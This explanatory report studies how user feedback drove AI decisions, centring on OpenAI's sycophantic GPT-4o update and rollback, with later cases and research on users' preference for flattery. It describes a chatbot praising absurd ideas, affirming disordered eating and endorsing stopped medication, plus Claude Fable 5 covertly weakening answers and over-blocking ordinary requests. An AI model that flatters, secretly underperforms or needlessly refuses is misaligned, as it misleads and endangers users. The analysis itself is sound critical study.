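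| Channel | What it records | What OpenAI has used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether a user liked one answer | Training, and launch decisions through A/B tests |
| Side-by-side choices | Which of two answers a user prefers | Training, and launch decisions through A/B tests |
| Usage and return rates | How often people use the product and come back | Launch decisions and company targets |
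| Support reports and emails | An experience in the user's own words | Raising an alarm |
| Public complaints | The same, often with examples that others can try | Raising an alarm |

Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that OpenAI had shifted towards training on user feedback rather than professional evaluations of the chatbot's answers. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to choose between side-by-side answers, and engineers turned these choices into a training signal, a method the company called "local user preference optimization". They found that early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this method did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o so much that engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that too much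 of it could make the model unsafe.

Usage figures became important more gradually. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of the product, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about whether a research demonstration impressed people. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

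In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a surge of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. The writers found these conversations incredible, and a thumbs-up from any of them would have counted in the model's favour.

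### How the update became sycophantic

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had made five major updates to it since May 2024. Engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

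OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic still. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

Changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the signal from users scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If the user signal has 35% of the weight, the candid answer still scores higher overall, because 0.65 × 0.3 is 0.195 and 0.35 × 0.4 is only 0.14. Now suppose another change reduces the candid answer's lead on the main signal from 0.3 to 0.2. Without the user signal, the candid answer would still score higher.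 With both changes, its weighted lead on the main signal falls to 0.65 × 0.2, or 0.13, and the flattering answer scores 0.01 higher overall. Training then reinforces flattery repeatedly, so even a small difference in reward can greatly change the model's behaviour.

These numbers are invented, but internal analysis after the release had a similar result. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams who examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

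### The decision to launch

Engineers built many candidate versions of the April update. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and A/B tested those on some users. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The *offline evaluations*, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, also looked good. But none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress than to block releases, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

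Such tests were possible by then, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic's research that year found that training on human feedback did not remove sycophancy and might encourage it. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he also asked what such tests would have shown, since a test helps only if it measures the fault well and someone acts on the result.

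In the last check before each launch, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk to the new model to catch problems that don't show up in the numbers. OpenAI and the New York Times describe the result differently. OpenAI wrote that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

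Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal finding, but they point to different failures. If the testers felt only a vague unease, OpenAI failed mainly to notice the error. If they had named the problem and were discussing it before the launch, the failure lay in reporting it upwards or in the decision itself. The New York Times account is more specific and relies on several employees, most of them anonymous. OpenAI was describing its own mistake, but it conceded that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

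OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the testers' subjective doubts. The testers could advise against a launch, but their doubts did not block one. OpenAI launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and a week later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The new training signal had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, and the test counted such ratings along with preferences between answers. Success in the test therefore showed that the training had worked, but it was little evidence that users' approval was a good target. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the ratings and the A/B test were two reviewers who shared an error. The expert testers were the more independent reviewer, and OpenAI overruled them.

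### From rollout to rollback

The repair took place over one long weekend:

- **Thursday, April 24.** OpenAI began to roll out the update.
- **Friday, April 25.** The rollout finished. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- **Sunday, April 27.** After two days of monitoring user feedback and other signals, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
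- **Monday, April 28.** OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to avoid destabilising the service.
- **Tuesday, April 29.** Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day, as Fortune reported.

OpenAI took about five days from the first day of the rollout to correct the problem, including roughly three days to notice it and decide to act. OpenAI did not say what it had changed in the system prompt, but Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, took the change to be the removal of an instruction to match the user's "vibe".

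The complaints were unusually useful because they came with examples, which let anyone see the fault without access to OpenAI's data. One user asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another described a business selling excrement on a stick, and it called the idea genius. Someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that the chatbot also reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

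But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries in the New York Times, OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. The company did not want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead says that OpenAI restored a version from November 2024. The New York Times account fits better with Altman's remark that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. It also fits with a complaint from late March, quoted by CTV News, that ChatGPT had begun to talk "like a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids".

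OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the next major model, says the company also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. It describes prompt changes as having a more limited effect than further training. OpenAI repaired the extreme flattery of HH in five days. But if the error was a sycophantic default model, it lasted more than four months, from March until at least August 7, when GPT-5 arrived.

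### Why users approved the update and then rejected it

Everyone who approved the update in the A/B test was a ChatGPT user, and so was nearly everyone who complained. Their verdicts differed partly because reactions to flattery can change over time. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment may be pleasant at first and irritating by the twentieth conversation, but a thumbs-up records only the reaction to one answer.

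After the launch, users could also compare their conversations. A person in an A/B test who reads that her business plan is brilliant cannot know whether any other plan would get the same praise. Once everybody had the update, people could test it with deliberately terrible ideas and post the results, and the flattery was much easier to recognise when they saw strangers receiving it too.

Finally, an A/B test averages over all users, so a version that 55 users in 100 prefer will win even if five of the others have spotted a serious fault. If those five complain publicly, they can show everyone the evidence. OpenAI's accounts do not distinguish between these three explanations, and all of them may be right.

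In Hirschman's terms, voice (users' complaints) led to the correction, while exit (users leaving) would have misled the company. Users of HH were more likely to return, so a company watching only for departures would have seen an improvement. Returning users can also include the people at most risk. In late 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, but either way a company that judges satisfaction by retention would count them as satisfied.

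### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process in its account of May 2:

- It would formally approve the model's behaviour before every launch and treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to the judgment of expert testers.
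- It would sometimes run an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a version and give direct feedback before launch.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let them choose between personalities, and explore "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour.

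The alpha phase lets people explain what bothers them before a launch, so the company can hear the kind of complaints that exposed HH while the new version still has few users. But volunteers are not typical users, and enthusiasts may be unusually tolerant.

There is good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy. In training GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, while GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. An A/B test could therefore now detect the fault that the April test had missed. The scores may somewhat understate GPT-5's sycophancy, because a model trained against one measure can learn to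 avoid what that measure detects while keeping subtler forms.

OpenAI's later work covered more than sycophancy. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of October 3 that drew on advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and reports that 65–80% fewer responses fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI also created a test for emotional reliance, which its launch process had not covered in April. Outside experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose Stanford laboratory compared it with GPT-4o, told the New York Times that it was better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

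The evidence on how much weight OpenAI gives to user approval is less reassuring. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that the company faced its fiercest competition yet. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of using these signals and could now benefit from the engagement they produced. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, adds that in his memo Altman also called for OpenAI to top LM Arena, a public ranking in which users choose between two models' answers. The Decoder, relaying a report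 by The Information, described signs that engagement metrics were taking precedence in post-training.

This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promises. A company can train on users' preferences and still block an update that fails a sycophancy test, and the GPT-5 results suggest that the two signals can offset each other. But the commercial pressure that shaped the April decision had grown by the end of the year. The most demanding promise, to block a launch on the testers' judgment when the A/B results are good, is also the hardest for outsiders to verify, because a company need not announce an update it never releases.

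### Was a quick repair enough?

The episode offers some support for releasing updates and fixing them quickly. In a weekend, users found a problem that the tests had missed, and OpenAI reversed the release in about a day. The company concluded that its evaluations would never catch everything and that real-world use helps reveal subtle problems. Heavier review also causes delays and false alarms.

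In this case, though, better review need not have taken much longer. The expert testers had already tried the model and voiced their doubts, so OpenAI could have acted on those doubts without commissioning new work. How much a veto for testers would delay updates in general depends on how often they object to sound ones, which OpenAI didn't report in either of its accounts. If testers wrongly objected to one sound update in four, and each objection caused a three-week delay, then five sound updates a year would mean a total delay of a little under four weeks on average.

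A rollback also cannot undo what people did on the model's advice. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If the update led one in 100,000 of them to make a harmful decision, that would be 5,000 people. Nobody has measured the true rate, and many of the worst published answers went to users who were testing the model. But a person who had really stopped taking medication and was praised for it might not start again after the rollback.

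The most serious harm on record is hard to attribute to those five days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began discussing suicide with it in March 2025, before the update, and died in April. Other cases came in the spring and summer, after HH had been withdrawn. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. New suits over GPT-4o were still appearing in July 2026, when *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reported one from a man with bipolar disorder.

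These cases are therefore weak evidence about the launch of HH, but they strongly suggest that the rollback did not fully fix the problem. The loudest complaints in April were about absurd flattery, and OpenAI responded by removing the version that flattered users most. People whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged were less likely to complain, because they often believed what it told them. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not tell how many such people there were. It learned of the problem gradually over the following months, from the study with MIT and from the emails and reports of disturbing conversations. GPT-4o remained the default model until August. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI then restored it as an option within days of removing it, because some users wanted it back.

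## Other reversals after user complaints

OpenAI's April 2025 rollback took about five days, and users helped by posting examples that anyone could check. Between August 2025 and July 2026, complaints also led OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to reverse decisions within days. Over the same period, however, users complained about faults in Claude for weeks before Anthropic found the causes. The biggest wave of protest over GPT-4o also did not keep the model available.

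### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. The company also offers the same model, with fewer safeguards, to a few vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has *classifiers*, filters that detect requests on risky subjects. If a request in the Claude app concerns certain work in cybersecurity or biology, the system passes it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

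At launch, Fable 5 would still answer requests about building frontier AI models, but less well, and without the user knowing. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. That wording listed methods such as modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal computations and making small changes to its weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

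Users could hardly have discovered this themselves, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary poor one. They learned of it from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, where Anthropic had disclosed it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that objections began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. A former Anthropic employee and safety experts who usually side with the company also objected.

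Anthropic backed down within about two days. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that requests caught by this safeguard would now go openly to Opus 4.8, like those on biology and cybersecurity. Programmers using the model's API, the interface for other software, would get a reason for each refusal.

The restriction itself remains in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, which limits help with work such as pretraining pipelines and AI chip design. Anthropic says Fable 5 could speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but who may lack comparable safeguards. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, had objected that Anthropic was keeping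 its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, an objection that applies equally to the visible restriction.

Making the safeguard visible also meant that users could see every downgrade and reword a request until it got through. A visible filter therefore has to be harder to evade, and it will probably catch more harmless requests. Anthropic had chosen the hidden version for this reason, and it warned in its apology that there would be more false alarms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, accepted Anthropic's reasoning but not its conclusion. If 3% of requests come from people who worry that Claude is secretly holding back, the review argued, the damage is far greater than from openly downgrading 0.3%. Those figures are only illustrative, but the argument is a good one, because every user who gets a disappointing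 answer about machine learning has reason to suspect a hidden downgrade and cannot check whether one happened.

The false alarms took much longer to reduce. The same review estimated that roughly 5% of ordinary requests set off one of Fable 5's filters. Anthropic did not loosen the biology filter until early August, about two months after the launch, when it cut the number of blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5 still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

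The episode also gives developers a reason to disclose less. Anthropic's critics could act only because the company had described the safeguard in writing. The LessWrong review pointed out that every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways users cannot see, and a company that never mentions such a measure avoids this kind of backlash.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and GPT-5 remained the default.

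Two studies examined what the protesters wrote on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts made by 381 accounts between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss a huge blow, while others grieved for it as a friend.

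Lai also asked what turned private disappointment into a protest about rights. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also demanded rights or a say in decisions, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Thirty-one posts is a small number, and people who write about coercion may be inclined to write about rights anyway. But the result suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change, and that offering users both models would have prevented much of it.

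The larger study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts by subject and by the reasons they gave. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Both studies sampled only people who used the hashtag, and the accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten posts each, so the studies are good evidence about the protesters but very weak evidence about ChatGPT's other users.

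OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Wu found that the protest peaked then, well after the outcry that had brought the model back. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement by saying that it had built the warmth and creative help that users missed into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share may understate the demand, since people who did not pay could not choose the model. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people.

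### Did the protest correct an error or undo a correction?

OpenAI had only partly fixed GPT-4o's flattery in April, and GPT-5 scored much better on OpenAI's tests for sycophancy. By bringing GPT-4o back, OpenAI therefore returned some users, at their own request, to a model with a known fault.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the protesters' claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, including ones with a grieving user, a person with suicidal thoughts and a teenager looking for an AI friend. They ran each conversation five times on each of three models: GPT-4o, the intermediate o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the GPT-5 family. An AI judge scored all 2,100 responses from 1 to 10 against clinical criteria.

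| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. In a conversation about self-harm by a minor, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis was only 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini did worse with a user who had panic attacks. It scored 7.64 for safe advice, compared with GPT-4o's 9.68, because it more readily gave advice that the criteria reserve for professionals.

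If these results are right, the protesters noticed a real change but misdescribed it. However, an AI judge may not perceive warmth as a person does. The user's lines were also fixed in advance, so the test could not show how a model's replies change what a person says next, which is how delusions and dependence develop. The test used GPT-5-mini, which is not the main model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

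OpenAI had made two decisions in August, to replace GPT-4o as the default and to remove it overnight. The first corrected a fault, and the protest did not reverse it. The second was a mistake even if GPT-5 was the better model, because people had built work and daily routines around GPT-4o. OpenAI later accepted that users had needed more time, and it gave two weeks' notice before retiring the model for good. On this reading, the pressure mostly corrected an error. But users chose whether to go back to GPT-4o, and those who did probably included many of the people most attached to it, for whom its faults mattered most.

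In September 2025, OpenAI limited this risk by beginning to switch some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model partway through, regardless of which model the user had selected. The protesters objected to that too, and about 8% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about this kind of intervention. Switching came closer to separating people's taste in models from their safety than removing the model or bringing it back had, but it also took away some of the choice that OpenAI had just given back.

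### Meta's Instagram feature and the summer's other withdrawals

In July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, a model that generates pictures, and built it into its apps. One feature let people ask Meta's chatbot for images that used photos from any public Instagram account as a reference. Meta said users could control this through their existing privacy settings, but their photos were available unless they opted out.

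Screenshots spread across Instagram, Threads and X. Users asked whether they had ever agreed to this, and privacy advocates argued that controls were of little use if most people did not understand them. Lacsina's *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* reported that Meta withdrew the feature less than a week after launch. Campaign India's *Meta removes controversial AI feature within days of launch* reported that the withdrawal came after four days and quoted Meta's admission that it had "missed the mark". Meta described the withdrawal as a pause for refinement and left open whether the feature would return.

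Market feedback is supposed to be weak when a product harms people other than the customer. Here the person who asked for the picture got what they wanted, and the people harmed were the owners of the photos. The complaints worked anyway, probably because the owners were Instagram users too, with a large audience on the platform they were complaining about. Someone who has no account but appears in another person's public photos would have been in a much weaker position.

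Google also withdrew an AI feature that summer, removing it from Google Earth after a single day (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*). Stan credits such reversals to regulators as well as the public, because new European rules on labelling AI content were about to take effect. Lacsina sees a general shift towards releasing products early and refining them after the public reacts. These cases can't show how well that approach works, because they include only features that were withdrawn.

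### Bugs that complaints could not identify

Complaints about Claude in August 2025 had no such quick effect. Anthropic described what happened in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September. Users began to report worse answers early in August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month and found three separate faults in the systems that run its models:

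- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, though the repair took until mid-September to reach every platform.
- From August 25, a configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.
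- Also from August 25, a change to the code that selects each next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates the code for the chips. Anthropic rolled the change back for one model on September 4 and for another on September 12.

The early complaints were so hard to interpret because a fault that affects few conversations raises the number of complaints only slightly. Suppose that one normal conversation in 1,000 leads to a complaint, and that ten in 1,000 do when the model is faulty. If the fault affects 0.8% of conversations, complaints rise by only about 7%, which a busy week or a popular post could also cause. If it affects 16%, complaints become almost two and a half times as common. Reports did jump on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a change its engineers regarded as routine.

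The pattern was also hard to see because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people repeatedly got bad responses while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules sensibly restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, but this made the complaints harder to investigate.

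Many users suspected that Anthropic was secretly weakening the model to save money. The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, and promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the live service. About six months later it published its similar account of Claude Code. Early complaints had again been hard to tell from noise, and one bug had lasted 15 days. That bug most resembles those of 2025, which lasted between eight and about 30 days. Two accounts are too few to show whether the new tests helped.

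### What the quick reversals had in common

| Case | Evidence available to everyone | Who applied the pressure | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o removed, August 2025 | The model was gone from the menu | Paying users | Returned for subscribers | About a day |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard, June 2026 | A paragraph in the system card | Prominent researchers | Made visible, but kept | About two days |
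| Instagram feature, July 2026 | Screenshots | Instagram users and privacy advocates | Withdrawn | Four days to a week |
| Claude's bugs, August 2025 | Scattered bad answers | Many separate users | Repaired | Eight to about 30 days |
| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | An announcement | An organised protest | No change | Never reversed |

The quick reversals all involved a fault that outsiders could point to without knowing anything about the company's systems. The fault did not have to be visible in use, since nobody had caught Fable 5 giving a weakened answer. But the complainants had evidence that they could all quote and that the company could not attribute to chance. Users of Claude in August 2025 had no such evidence.

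It is less clear that the complainants' influence matters. Well-known researchers led the objections to Fable 5, and their standing probably explains some of the speed of the reversal. But the protest that brought back GPT-4o came largely from people without any special standing, and Lai found only 381 accounts posting in English under its hashtag in the first nine days. Being organised did not seem to be enough either, since the protesters failed to save the model in February, when they had six months' experience and were posting more than ever.

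An easy fix helps, but it doesn't explain why some corrections took days and others took weeks. Meta could switch off a feature that hardly anyone relied on yet, OpenAI still had GPT-4o running, and Anthropic already had a visible fallback for other subjects. Most of the bugs in Claude were also easy to reverse once engineers knew the cause, so most of the delay came from finding it. The difficulty of the fix better explains why Fable 5's false alarms lasted. Everyone could see them from the first day, but it takes time to build a filter that blocks fewer harmless requests without admitting more dangerous ones.

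The failed protest in February shows that these conditions together do not guarantee a reversal. The loss was obvious, the protesters were organised, and the model still existed and remained available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But by then OpenAI believed its newer models had the qualities users had missed, and few people still chose GPT-4o.

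### Publicity or lost revenue?

None of these companies has published figures showing that customers left before a reversal. Anthropic and Meta acted so fast that cancellations could hardly have shown up in their accounts. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that US export controls took the model offline for 18 days almost immediately after the reversal. Later usage figures for Fable 5 would therefore not help much, because it would be impossible to separate customers who left over the hidden safeguard from those who left because the model was unavailable.

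The protesters seldom wrote about leaving. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, and some of those discussed other ways to reach the same model. Lai suggests that many users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's system, so moving to a rival would not have preserved it. In Hirschman's terms, voice was their only option. But people who had left for a rival had less reason to keep posting under the hashtag, so the two studies probably undercount departures.

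Fear of losing customers may still have mattered. OpenAI said it restored GPT-4o after feedback from Plus and Pro subscribers, and it restored the model only for paying users. That is the best sign in any of these cases that revenue influenced a decision, though OpenAI could also have restricted access because running an old model for everyone would have cost more. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5. The filing gave Anthropic a reason to avoid a public quarrel with its most expert customers, but nothing on record connects it with the apology.

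Publicity is therefore the better-supported explanation for the speed of the reversals, especially at Anthropic and Meta. It is harder for outsiders to establish whether executives were worried about their reputation in itself or about losing customers because of it. Comparing cancellations in the hours before each reversal with those in an ordinary week would provide better evidence, but only the companies have that data.

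## Errors that users cannot see or that they reward

The complaints that got quick results in 2025 and 2026 came from people who disliked something they could identify. Market feedback works much less well when users like the error, when the harm falls on someone else, or when the harm is slow or hard to trace to the product.

A simple sum shows how these conditions distort the signal a developer receives. Suppose that a chatbot's behaviour gives its user a benefit *B*, does the user harm *H*, and does harm *E* to other people. Its real value is B − H − E, but the user's ratings and loyalty reflect only

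B − sH

where *s* is the share of the harm that the user notices and blames on the product. Harm to other people is missing altogether, and if *s* is small, harm to the user hardly counts either. With B = 3, H = 4, E = 0 and s = 0.25, the user values the behaviour at +2 although it leaves the user worse off by 1. Training on such ratings will reinforce it.

### Flattery that users prefer

Flattery is the best-studied error that users like. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users said they had done. The researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by writers the forum had found at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

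The preprint also reported two experiments on how such answers affect people, and the journal version in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), added a third. In two of the three, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares those who got flattering answers with those who got critical ones.

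| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Yet people rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher for quality, trusted the flattering model more, and said they were more likely to use it again. They described the two chatbots as objective equally often, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). This may be partly because the models rarely said outright that the user was right. When a user asked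 about pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed for two years, the model called this "unconventional" and suggested a sympathetic motive.

A developer that compared these two chatbots in an A/B test would therefore choose the flattering one, as OpenAI did in April 2025. But the experiments had no neutral chatbot. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues told one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "morally unacceptable". Users may have preferred the flattering chatbot partly because they disliked being condemned by the other. The criticism may also have made them unusually contrite.

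Two of the same researchers later helped fill this gap. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots: one that flattered the user, one that presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one that challenged the user. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single flattering conversation were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no less able to see that person's side, than those who had a neutral one. The preference for flattery therefore holds up against a fairer comparison, but flattery's effect on judgment is less certain. The two teams measured somewhat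 different things, though, since people can feel more justified without blaming anyone else more.

Neither project compared flattery with a chatbot's ordinary manner, which is the comparison a developer needs when deciding whether to change that manner. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with its default behavior and with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to flatter mildly, or to flatter strongly. They asked it factual questions and then argued with its answers. Under this pressure, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, and the strong flatterer 8.7%.

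About 200 people then discussed public policy with one of the four versions, and about 200 others got advice on their emails. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but they rated neither flattering version above the default. With only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. Still, their results suggest that user ratings discourage developers from reducing flattery more than they encourage them to add it. A company that wanted to raise its model's accuracy under pressure, from 60% to 82%, would have to accept lower user satisfaction.

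Someone who wants comfort after a bereavement is not making a mistake, and a developer that supplies it is not necessarily making one either. But what people say they want often differs from what they choose, and market feedback records only the choices. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey on what people expect of AI in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 228 people said they wanted emotional support and reassurance much more from friends and family than from AI. These stated wishes may not be people's real ones, though, since they may simply sound more respectable. The case for calling flattery an error is clearest when someone asks for an assessment, gets praise, and takes the praise for an assessment.

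### Training models to win an audience

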